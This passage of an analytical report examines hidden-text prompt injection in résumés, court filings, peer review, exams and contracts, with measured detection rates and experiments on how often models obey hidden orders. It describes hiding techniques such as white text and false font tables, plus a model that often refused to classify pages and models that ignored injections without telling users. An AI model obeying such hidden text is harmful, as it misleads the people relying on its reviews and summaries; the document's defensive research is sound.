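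This trap did what the authors claimed theirs was for. The phrases did not favour any paper, and the people who set the trap also enforced the rule. The trap would still have missed a reviewer who noticed the phrases and deleted them, or whose chatbot did not follow the instruction. An honest reviewer who pasted the paper into a text editor would also find the hidden instruction, and might reasonably but wrongly suspect the author of planting it.

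### Job applications

A few preprints show little about how common hidden text is. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The résumés were meant for recruiters and the software that sorts applicants for them.

Of the résumés, 83,277 had passed through hireEZ's applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and covered July 2019 to December 2025.

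Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The cheaper one works in two steps:

1. Rules pick out text that a person would hardly see, such as type smaller than 4 points, type in nearly the same colour as its background, or type that leaves almost no ink on the displayed page.
2. A language model reads only those passages and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

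The other detector gives a vision model an image of every page and the extracted text, and asks it to identify any text that is not visible on the page. Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand and counted a case only if the text was invisible or hard to see and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
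|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision model only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rules-based detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, leftovers from file conversion and unusual headers or footers. The vision model often erred by reporting visible text as hidden. After weighting by group size, 86.1% of the rules-based detector's flags and 92.7% of the vision model's flags were correct.

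Zhang and colleagues used the rules-based detector for the full count because it cost less than a hundredth as much per file. It flagged 993 résumés in the applicant-matching set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking-system set (0.91%), or about 1% overall.

They call this a conservative lower bound, but that overstates its certainty because about 14% of the flags are probably false alarms. Removing them would lower the rates to about 1.0% and 0.8%, assuming the detector was equally accurate on both sets.

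The detector also missed some cases, and the hand check gives only a rough upper limit on how many. It found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, which is consistent with up to about 3% of unflagged résumés containing it. Among 61,151 résumés, that would be about 1,800 missed cases, more than twice the 793 that the rules-based detector flagged in the same comparison.

#### Hidden skills and hidden commands

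The hidden text contained only information, with no instructions to the software, in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the applicant-matching set and 95.7% of those in the tracking-system set. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement.

Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but only the remaining 4% to 10% contained instructions. The rest resembles the false renewal clause in the supplier's contract, although a hidden claim in a résumé may be true. The researchers did not check whether applicants had the skills they listed, but even a true claim fails the soundness test if it is not visible on the page.

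Zhang and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the preference. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare these with the job's requirements. A command to hire the applicant fits none of the fields and may be dropped, whereas a hidden skill goes into the skills field and can count towards a match.

The same trick is old, partly because it could also work on software without a language model. From late 2019 to the end of 2023, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of the tracking-system résumés in each half-year. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the applicant-matching set, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

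Zhang and colleagues think publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the decline. They did not ask any applicants, so both explanations are guesses.

By contrast, Duke University's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the trend as "accelerating quickly" and says the number of altered résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Both accounts can be right, because the announcement counts résumés and the falling figures are percentages. If the number of altered résumés rose sevenfold while their share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore reflects growth in applications, not a growing tendency to hide text, but recruiters still have more altered files to deal with.

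Kingery also describes the 1% as résumés with hidden instructions, but most contained none. An employer relying on that description might buy a filter that looks for commands and miss more than nine in ten cases.

#### Why published rates range from 0.01% to 10%

The staffing company ManpowerGroup told the New York Times in 2025 that it found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI. The job site Indeed reports a far lower figure. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe how it samples 5% of each day's uploaded résumés and has a language model flag suspected attempts to manipulate screening software. They estimate a rate of at least about 0.01%.

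Much of this thousandfold difference depends on what each organisation counts.

| Source | What counts as a case | Share of résumés |
|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup | Hidden text | About 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, rules only | Text that looks hidden | About 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, both steps | Hidden text that seems intended to influence screening | About 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, instructions only | Hidden commands | About 0.07% |
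| Augey and colleagues | Mainly commands and other attempts to override the screening | At least 0.01% |

The 0.07% comes from applying the two percentages for instructions to the flagged résumés, which gives about 139 files. Comparing mainly instructions in both studies reduces hireEZ's rate from a hundred times Indeed's to about seven times. Different applicants or detectors could explain the remaining difference, and Indeed's figure is a minimum.

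Different definitions of hidden text explain less of the gap between hireEZ's and ManpowerGroup's rates. Counting everything that looked hidden, deliberate or not, would only double hireEZ's rate to about 2%. ManpowerGroup's figure came from a press interview rather than a published study, so it is hard to say whether its applicants hide more text or its software flags more harmless formatting.

Even commands can be hard to classify. Augey and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini did not flag the line "Just Hire Me". They consider such phrases ambiguous because the applicant may be making a sincere plea or trying to direct the software.

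#### What happened to the applicants

HireEZ added both detectors to its product. Nobody knows whether hidden text won anyone an interview, because the data did not include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the attacks on working systems because that could have harmed applicants. According to Kingery, a person makes all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, but that person could still be relying on a match that hidden keywords had improved.

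Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that people may have used templates that already contained it. White text in a résumé is therefore a good reason to ask the applicant about it, but it isn't proof of cheating.

### Court filings

In a Connecticut court case in the summer of 2026, the person who hid the text admitted it. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in a dispute involving access to health records. A clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond as required.

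On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a new motion with hidden text under its heading and again at the end. The text told any AI model that read the motion to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. The type was white and 3 points high, according to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026). A second document filed the same day contained a shorter version of the text.

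The court said in an order that the two documents "seemed to have extra 'white space'" compared with Elliott's other filings. Nobody at the court used a detection tool. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) credits Judge Walter Spader, who was working through the case on paper, with noticing this, while Koebler credits someone working for the court.

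White text doesn't show on a printed page, so the paper copy could show only the gaps. Someone had to go back to the electronic file to read the instructions. Elliott's earlier filings also helped, because they showed what his documents normally looked like. A reader with only one of his filings might have taken the gaps for clumsy formatting.

On 31 July, the court warned Elliott about concealed text and ordered him to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the judge's findings that he then hid content in three more documents. One contained a line of nonsense in white text. Two more, filed on the morning of the hearing, contained a greeting expressing hope that the reader couldn't see it and a hidden link to a video.

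At the hearing, Elliott described himself as a dutiful citizen auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the court's earlier orders had consisted of the single word "denied", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke.

Elliott's defence has the same weakness as that of the authors who claimed to be trapping lazy reviewers. He could have tested whether software was reading his motion by asking for a harmless phrase, but he asked for a result in his favour. Spader did not believe him and pointed out that he could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words.

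The hidden text did not affect the case. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and that Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still treated the attempt as misconduct because Elliott had aimed the instruction at any AI tool that a reader, including the defendant's lawyers, might use.

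Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side has no chance to answer. He also wrote that Connecticut's new court rule on AI, which requires people to verify what AI tools produce, addresses unreliable output but does not cover someone who manipulates the input.

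Spader could have imposed a harsher sanction, but he let the lawsuit continue and withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott now has to bring paper copies of his documents to the clerk's office. Printing removes white text, false ToUnicode tables and anything else that exists only in the electronic file.

The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a Russian report based on Koebler's article, relays Elliott's objection that light grey text could remain on the printed page and enter the court's system when the clerk scanned it. His objection is reasonable if the printer reproduces the grey, since OCR can read text too faint for a person to notice.

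The Insider reports that Koebler's publication, 404 Media, also tried the motion on ChatGPT, which advised against granting it. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed and ignored them. A lawyer who had asked only for a ruling might not have learned that the instructions were there.

Spader found no earlier US court decision on the subject, but he found one from Brazil. In May 2026, a labour court there had sanctioned lawyers who used white text to try to manipulate the court's AI tool, and Techdirt reports that it fined them. The Brazilian case carried a more immediate risk than Elliott's because that court did use AI on filings.

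### Classrooms

Teachers hide text in assignments to find out which students give the work to a chatbot. Here the student is the reader who misses the hidden text.

Jason Gibson teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes an online question about the Industrial Revolution on his midterm exam. Gibson added a line of white text on a white background, telling an AI system to mention Madagascar in its answer. The word appeared in 32 of the 35 answers.

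Gibson had expected ten or fewer. According to IBTimes UK's *Professor Goes Viral After Hidden AI Trap Exposes 32 ChatGPT Cheaters*, one essay contained the words "Madagascar wore a toaster to a basketball game". Gibson concluded that the students had not reread their answers before handing them in.

He gave the 32 students no credit for that part of the exam and let them appeal. Two did, and Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, reports that one succeeded. She had used dark mode, which made the white text visible against a dark background, and she followed the text because she took it for a real instruction.

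Her appeal exposes a flaw in the trap. The trap worked only if students couldn't read the hidden line, but that depended on each student's display settings. A blind student using a screen reader might have heard the line as part of the question, and a student who pasted the question into a program that removed the white colour might have seen it. An honest student who then followed the instructions carefully would look guilty.

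The figures of 32 and 35 come from Gibson's own account of one class, and no one has independently checked the students' original files. They do not measure how many students used AI or how often chatbots obey hidden text. Dagens' *Professor’s secret AI trap catches 32 students* points out that the word does not reveal which chatbot a student used or whether it wrote the whole answer.

A controlled test would measure how often the trap wrongly flags answers that people are known to have written themselves, and how often it catches answers known to come from particular chatbots. Gibson had neither kind of answer. The three students whose answers lacked the word "Madagascar" may have written them themselves, typed the question into a chatbot by hand, or deleted the word before submitting.

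An earlier classroom trap, which Will Teague described in a 2025 HuffPost essay, gives some idea of how many AI users such traps miss. Teague's hidden text identified 33 of 122 papers as AI-generated. When he told the class and invited confessions, 14 more students admitted using AI. The trap had therefore missed at least 14 of 47 users, or 30%, and the share would be higher if some students did not confess. Teague thought the method was probably no longer useful because so many people knew about it.

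The Madagascar answers also show how little some people check. The hidden text had produced visible sentences that made no sense, and dozens of students submitted them. These students had less reason to read carefully than a manager about to sign a contract, but their errors were also much easier to spot.

### How much remains undiscovered?

The number of known cases depends on how many people hide text and what share of them are caught. Ten known cases could mean 20 in total if half are caught, or 1,000 if 1% are. A reader cannot tell from the ten cases alone which total is closer.

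Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on the same résumés, so their data allow a rough estimate. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second.

The vision model found an estimated 558 real cases, and the rules-based detector also found 517 of them (92.7%). If the rules-based detector catches that share of all cases, the roughly 683 real cases it found imply a total of about 737. The two detectors together found about 724, so they would have missed about 13.

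That is far below the 1,800 missed cases that the hand check could not rule out, and it is probably too low. The calculation assumes that a case one detector misses is no harder than average for the other, but both were designed to find text that the page does not visibly show. Both could easily miss a résumé in which the applicant used a false ToUnicode table to turn "2 years" into "12 years". The rules would not pick it out because the type would have a normal size and colour, and the vision model might overlook one changed number in a long document.

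The other discoveries also depended on particular clues.

| Setting | What gave the hidden text away | What could escape the same check |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Recognisable instructions to an AI reviewer | False results or claims that contain no instruction |
| Résumés | Type too small, pale or faint to see | Visible words that software extracts differently |
| Connecticut filing | White gaps on a printed page | Replaced wording, or hidden text that takes up no space |

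The known cases therefore overrepresent careless people and simple methods. Few of them involve false ToUnicode tables, which could mean that hardly anyone uses such tables or that hardly anyone checks for them.

They are also weak evidence of how often hidden text changes a decision. Elliott's hidden text had no effect, and the outcomes for the job applicants are unknown. People are also less likely to discover successful attacks, because the result can look like an ordinary AI error and give them no reason to examine the file.

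## Do current models ignore hidden instructions?

When reporters gave ChatGPT Matthew Elliott's motion, it advised against granting it, despite a hidden instruction to agree. If most models now read commands in a document without following them, hidden text matters much less than it did a few years ago. A hidden demand for praise would not improve an AI review, and a supplier could not use hidden text to make the buyer's AI tool omit the renewal terms from its summary.

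In Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, the search consultant Myriam Jessier argues that hidden commands no longer work on current models. She writes that AI services now scan for phrases typical of such commands and keep documents separate from the user's request. Microsoft's *spotlighting*, for example, encodes a document's text so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's words. Jessier also asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, to summarise a web page with a hidden order to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The order had no effect on either summary.

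The cabbage test is weak evidence because no chatbot could produce an answer that long, even one that follows hidden instructions. Jessier also concedes that hidden commands still seem to work on some software for reviewing academic papers. Larger experiments support the objection better.

### Instructions from real web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases common in injected instructions. Across these addresses and two smaller sources, they confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information sent before the page). Page styling hid 59% of the rest.

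To test whether such instructions work, the researchers picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Form of the page | What the model receives | Instruction followed | Run failed |
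|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Words only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | Words, markup, comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | Words and structure of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The smallest models had the highest rate, following 8% of plain-text instructions, while larger models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of them. The two commercial models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instruction in only 5 of their 800 runs.

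Many runs on HTML and raw responses failed because the input was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so the failures explain little of the difference between HTML and plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think the markup helps because it shows the model that an instruction was in a hidden part of the page, a clue that plain text removes.

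These low rates apply mostly to blunt commands. The researchers searched for phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions, so they would have missed subtler instructions without such wording. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, which plainly conflicts with a request for a summary. Some plain-text runs may also have contained no instruction, because an instruction in an HTTP header is not part of the page's text. The rate for instructions that reached the model could therefore be higher than 3.9%.

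The two commercial models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their runs, compared with 4.8% for the smallest models. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Hidden orders to raise a grade

The best evidence for the objection comes from a grading experiment in *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). AI models graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers out of 10, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria. The researchers then added an instruction to award full marks, either as one sentence or as a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of about 40,000 trials.

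The order raised the scores from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed. On the longer papers, an order at the beginning or in the middle could raise the score Gemini 3 Pro gave by more than one mark, but an order at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, gave nearly two extra marks on average.

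Each paper also received grades without the order, so this experiment measures the order's effect. These particular orders would have had little effect on the grades of a teacher who used Claude Opus 4.5, but the teacher almost certainly wouldn't have learned of the student's attempt. The three more capable models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. They mentioned the long version less often than the short one, perhaps because the long version told them not to mention it.

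When a tool ignores a hidden command without reporting it, other hidden content in the same file can go undiscovered. If the supplier had hidden both a command and a false renewal clause, a warning about the command would have given the manager a reason to inspect the contract.

Asking a model to look for injections does not guarantee a useful warning either. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to classify 18,350 web pages as attacked or clean. Fable 5.1 often refused to answer, including for 42.0% of attacked pages and 18.2% of clean pages when it received them as HTML. At these rates, if 1% of pages contained an attack, a refused page would have only a 2.3% chance of containing one. The test measured detection, so it does not show how often these models would obey an injection during ordinary work.

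### Why AI peer reviews gave different results

In experiments with peer reviews, models followed hidden instructions much more often. Search Engine Journal describes a study that Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin published in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. They hid instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested five kinds of instruction in three positions and repeated the runs five times, collecting 42,000 outputs.

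An earlier version of the study, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, reported 5,600 trials on papers that appeared before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. The published figures are higher for most of the instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, Torrielli (2025) explains that the team uploaded the files through the ordinary web chats, as a human reviewer would.

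| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT, early version | Gemini, early version | ChatGPT, published | Gemini, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 92.9% | 85.6% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.3% | 89.8% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Insert a phrase with lookalike letters | 90.3% | 88.8% | 94.3% | 88.2% |

The figures for positive reviews are hard to interpret because models tend to praise papers even without hidden instructions. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, examined 1,000 AI reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the instructions could have raised those models' rates by less than five percentage points.

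The refusals are better evidence that the systems followed hidden instructions, since a chatbot would rarely refuse to review an ordinary conference paper. The published study also tested a hidden instruction to send the user to a website instead of writing a review. Both systems followed it more than 98% of the time, which would not happen by chance in ordinary reviews.

Instructions to write a harsh review also had a clear effect in the early version, although ChatGPT followed them only 52.8% of the time and Gemini 79%. Torrielli's team scored the tone of each review from −1 to 1. Human reviews of rejected papers averaged 0.816, so even rejections used mostly positive language. Gemini's reviews averaged −0.007 when it followed the instruction.

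A medical experiment started from a much lower acceptance rate. *Invisible Text Injection* describes tests in May 2025 of three commercial models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers used a sound manuscript and three versions with scientific flaws in the methods, results or discussion. They also varied the request to the model, from neutral to explicitly calling for rejection. Journal Metrics reports that a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, apparently the published version of the paper, found that hidden text raised acceptance from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%.

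The age of the models probably explains some of the difference between this result and that of the grading experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are newer than the models the medical researchers tested. The Turin study's publication date is less informative, because "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" are names of services whose models change.

Wording probably matters too. Wanjura and colleagues used a plain demand for full marks. The Turin team made some instructions look like notes that belonged in the paper and others like official settings for the AI system. Sahoo and colleagues (2025) tested invisible text and other manipulations intended to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Sharma reports in *Hidden text in PDFs may be fooling AI paper reviewers* that Sahoo's team tried 15 methods on 13 models with 200 papers. On some open-source models, up to 86.26% of decisions flipped. Closed-source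 models did better, but more elaborate deceptions still worked on some of them after cruder ones failed.

An author can also test an instruction before submitting the paper. Zhou (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, compared fixed instructions with ones that a program had repeatedly improved against a simulated AI reviewer. Both kinds often got full scores from leading models. A model's resistance to one fixed instruction therefore does not show how it would handle one optimised for it.

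Hidden instructions also worked outside the laboratory in 2026. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that ICML's trap caught hundreds of reviewers. Their chatbots must have followed the organisers' hidden instruction. Nobody knows how many other chatbots ignored it, and models may be more likely to follow a request for a harmless phrase than a demand for a perfect score.

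### The invisible sixth problem

Even when a model refuses suspicious commands, hidden text can change the task it performs. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, a post dated November 2026, describes an experiment with two algebra quizzes. Both displayed the same five problems and an optional challenge. The second quiz also had several additions in its extracted text:

- a request for the AI system to identify its provider and version
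- a request involving a cryptographic signature
- an instruction that alluded to the film *The Shining*
- a change in the order of two visible problems
- a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0

Howard gave each quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a new session. He asked for a complete worked answer sheet and did not mention hidden text.

With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered quiz, they ignored the reference to *The Shining*, did not provide the signature and did not visibly answer the question about their identity. They also kept the visible problems in their displayed order. But both solved the sixth problem, correctly finding that t is 3 or 8.

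Both assistants noted in their answer sheets that the problem was not part of the visible quiz. Claude wrote that it was only in the PDF's text and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that notes addressed to AI were "document content, not instructions", then gave the solution.

Howard ran each test only once per assistant, so we can't tell from his four answer sheets how often this happens. The extra algebra did no harm, and a teacher who read the notes would have known about the hidden problem. Still, the result shows why it is difficult to apply any rule that tells a model to ignore instructions in documents. Every problem on a quiz is an instruction to solve something, and Howard had asked the assistants to follow those instructions, so they had to decide which ones belonged to the quiz.

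Business documents create the same ambiguity. If the manufacturer asked its AI tool to complete a supplier's questionnaire, the tool would have to answer the questions in the file, and a hidden question about the manufacturer's budget would look like any other. To leave it out for the right reason, the tool would need to know that the question was not visible on the page, or that the manufacturer had not authorised it to disclose the budget.

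### A false fact gives no order

A model that ignores every instruction in a document could still repeat the false renewal clause, because doing so only requires following the manager's request to report the renewal terms.

| Hidden text | What it tells the model to do | Would refusing hidden orders help? |
|---|---|---|
| A command to leave out the renewal terms | Change the summary | Yes |
| An extra question in a supplier's questionnaire | Do more of the task the user set | Only if the model can tell that the question does not belong |
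| A false renewal clause | Nothing | No |
| A false claim to hold a security certificate | Nothing | No |

Models can repeat misleading text far more often than they follow hidden commands. When Li gave three models only misleading extracted text, with no command in it, they repeated the error every time. In the web-page study, even the smallest models followed no more than 8% of hidden commands. These figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and tasks, but resisting commands does not help a model reject a false fact.

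Most of the applicants whose hidden text Zhang and colleagues found had hidden only information, so they would not have to change anything if every hiring system ignored hidden commands.

Text can also influence a model's judgement without stating a false fact. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a paper's abstract raised AI review scores without changing the science. On a 10-point scale, the strongest attack raised scores by an average of 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points for GPT 5.4 Mini. The reworded abstracts were visible, so a human reviewer could have read and judged them. Human reviewers would not see the rewording if someone put it only in the extracted text, although Gal did not test this.

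Developers could train models to doubt factual claims as well as commands. This could work for claims that a model can check elsewhere, such as the population of a city. But a private contract is usually the only source for its terms, so an AI tool that refused to believe the renewal clause could not do the job the company bought it for.

### Why plain text does not show what was visible

A model can flag some false facts because they are implausible. But a competently forged contract term is plausible, and the text alone doesn't show whether the term was visible on the page.

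Suppose supplier contract A displays a clause that ends the agreement unless both parties renew it in writing. Contract B displays automatic renewal, but its false ToUnicode table makes software extract contract A's clause instead. If the contracts are otherwise identical, software extracts the same text from both.

A model that works only from this text receives the same input in both cases. For any question q, the chance of each possible answer must therefore be the same:

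*P(answer | x(A), q) = P(answer | x(B), q)*

If the model reports the displayed clause in contract A correctly 99% of the time, it will give the false account of contract B 99% of the time. Training the model to be suspicious would not help, because it would warn about the clause in contract A as often as the one in contract B.

This is the reverse of the purchasing officer's problem. A more intelligent model would not solve it, because the extracted text lacks the information the model needs.

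Commands to an AI system are easier to spot in plain text than false contract terms. A supply contract has no ordinary reason to address an AI system, so a model can treat a sentence that does as suspicious, even if the sentence was visible. A false renewal clause is harder to spot because supply contracts ordinarily contain renewal clauses.

A careless supplier might add a white sentence instead of replacing the printed one, which would leave two contradictory renewal clauses in the extracted text. The model could flag the contradiction and refer the manager to page 41. But it could not determine which clause was displayed, and it might choose the wrong one without mentioning the other.

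To tell the clauses apart, the model needs some record of how the document looks. A web page's HTML can provide this through its styling rules, and for a PDF, a service can supply an image of each page. Both assistants in Howard's experiment reported that the sixth problem was missing from the visible quiz, so they must have had some information beyond the text. But an image helps only if the model compares it with the text and tells the user when the two differ, which GPT-5.4 mostly failed to do in Liu and Ming's tests.

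## Can software find or remove the hidden content before the AI reads it?

Once a service has converted the supplier's contract to plain text, the model cannot tell which renewal clause the page displays. Software that inspects the file earlier still has access to the page, the fonts and the layers. Developers have four main kinds of defence:

| Defence | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
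| Text classifier | The extracted text | Flags passages that resemble commands to an AI system |
| File scanner | The code inside the file | Flags structures that can make the text differ from the page |
| Dual-view check | The extracted text and an image of the page | Flags differences between them |
| Render-based ingestion | An image of the page | Gives the model only what the image contains |

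### Classifiers that read the extracted text

The simplest defence checks only the extracted text. The service divides the text into passages and gives each one to a classifier, a model trained to score how closely a passage resembles an attack. If any score exceeds a set threshold, the service blocks the file or refers it to a person. This method takes little computing power and works with any file format.

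Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, on their CrackedPDFs benchmark. They started with 4,983 one-page PDFs that a program generated from 14 templates, such as invoices, memos and lecture handouts. From these they built a collection of 29,322 files, of which 9,774 contain a hidden instruction to an AI system. The other 19,548 are harmless and include both clean originals and matched copies, which come from the same originals as the files with hidden instructions. The matched copies make it harder for a detector to score well by recognising traces of the program that made the files.

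The final test used 2,919 files, 973 of them altered. All versions of a document were in the same set, either training or test, so no detector had trained on another version of a test file.

PromptGuard caught only 25.2% of the altered files, missing about three out of four hidden instructions. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.390. This implies that about 86% of its flags were correct, so it raised few false alarms.

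Another text-only model, which scored files by their distinctive words, classified every test file correctly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not accept this as evidence of a good detector. The model relied heavily on stock phrases and on fixed markers that their program had put around each hidden instruction to help them validate the files. An attacker's file would not contain those markers. A vendor's detector could also get a perfect score by relying on features specific to its test files.

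Even a classifier that recognised every command would pass the false renewal clause, which contains no command.

### Scanners that look inside the file

Liu and Ming's scanner ignores what the text says and checks only the structure of the file:

1. It opens the PDF and reads the fonts, layers and drawing instructions.
2. It checks them against rules for each family of gaps, such as replacement text, text drawn in a mode that paints nothing, switched-off layers and incomplete font data.
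3. It reports every match. A match counts as high-confidence if the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely resembles a confirmed gap.

Because the rules do not depend on wording, the scanner can flag a hidden contract term as easily as a hidden command. In a self-test, the rules caught all 25 gaps. Liu and Ming wrote the rules for those gaps, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they would catch a new way of hiding content.

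In their collections of web PDFs and academic papers, one file can count in several of the four families, so the separate rates give only a range for the share of files flagged:

| Collection | Any finding | High-confidence finding |
|---|---|---|
| Web PDFs | 1.5% to 2.7% | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Academic papers | 6.8% to 10.0% | 6.8% to 6.9% |

Nearly all the high-confidence flags in the academic papers were for incomplete fonts, which are common in LaTeX files. Some of the flags may have been correct, since Liu and Ming checked only 30 files by hand.

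A company could reduce its workload by acting only on high-confidence findings, but it would then ignore every warning about reading order, including one that might have revealed the scrambled price schedule in the supplier's contract.

Liu and Ming tried the scanner on seven samples from an open-source toolkit for testing hidden prompts. It flagged five but missed text in the file's metadata and text that used zero-width Unicode characters. Neither was among the 25 gaps it was designed to find.

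Other software can remove zero-width characters. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* includes a cleaning step that strips control characters and converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFKC. For web pages, it also removes hidden and off-screen elements but keeps the visible text. Stripping zero-width characters can leave Persian words misspelled and break up some emoji. NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, so lookalikes need a separate check.

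The scanner's main advantage is speed. It averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while drawing the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same machine. For 10,000 papers, that is about 50 minutes instead of 56 hours. Liu and Ming therefore recommend running the scanner first, then comparing page and text for the files it flags. If it flagged 10% of the papers, comparing those files would take another five and a half hours.

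Some extraction software removes suspicious text instead of flagging it. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in Liu and Ming's tests that advertised a filter for hidden prompts. It blocked three of the eleven kinds of hidden text: text of almost zero size, text flattened to zero height and text on a switched-off layer. It let through the other eight, including white and transparent text, and also returned the false text from an altered ToUnicode table.

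A stricter filter could also delete legitimate text. If it removed all invisible text, it would remove nearly every word of a scanned contract, and the service would have to recover them from the image.

### A detector that combines text and structure

Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best detector combines measurements of the file, such as how much text is white, tiny or off the page, with the extracted text. The researchers removed the known markers from that text first.

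| Test files | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 973 altered | 971 | 2 |
| 1,946 harmless | 78 | 1,868 |

The detector caught 99.8% of the altered files and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.960. The best model that used structure alone scored 0.651. When the researchers retrained the combined detector with randomly shuffled labels, its score fell to 0.500, the score it would get by flagging every file. This suggests the original labels contained a real pattern for it to learn.

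Its false alarms were unevenly spread. On a set containing only the altered files and their matched copies, it was right 95.9% of the time, making about 80 errors in 1,946 files. If both tests used the same threshold, two of those errors were missed attacks and almost all of the 78 false alarms were on matched copies. The false-alarm rate would then be about 8% for matched copies and close to zero for clean originals. A company's own rate would depend on whether its files were more like the matched copies or the clean originals.

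The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods that the researchers had kept out of its training. For acrostics, which spell out a message in the first letters of words or lines, it gave the altered file a higher score than its matched clean copy in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the message was hidden in tiny characters, the altered file always scored higher than its copy, but the detector was still poor at picking out the altered files from all the harmless ones. A company would face this harder task, because a supplier who alters a contract does not send a clean copy for comparison.

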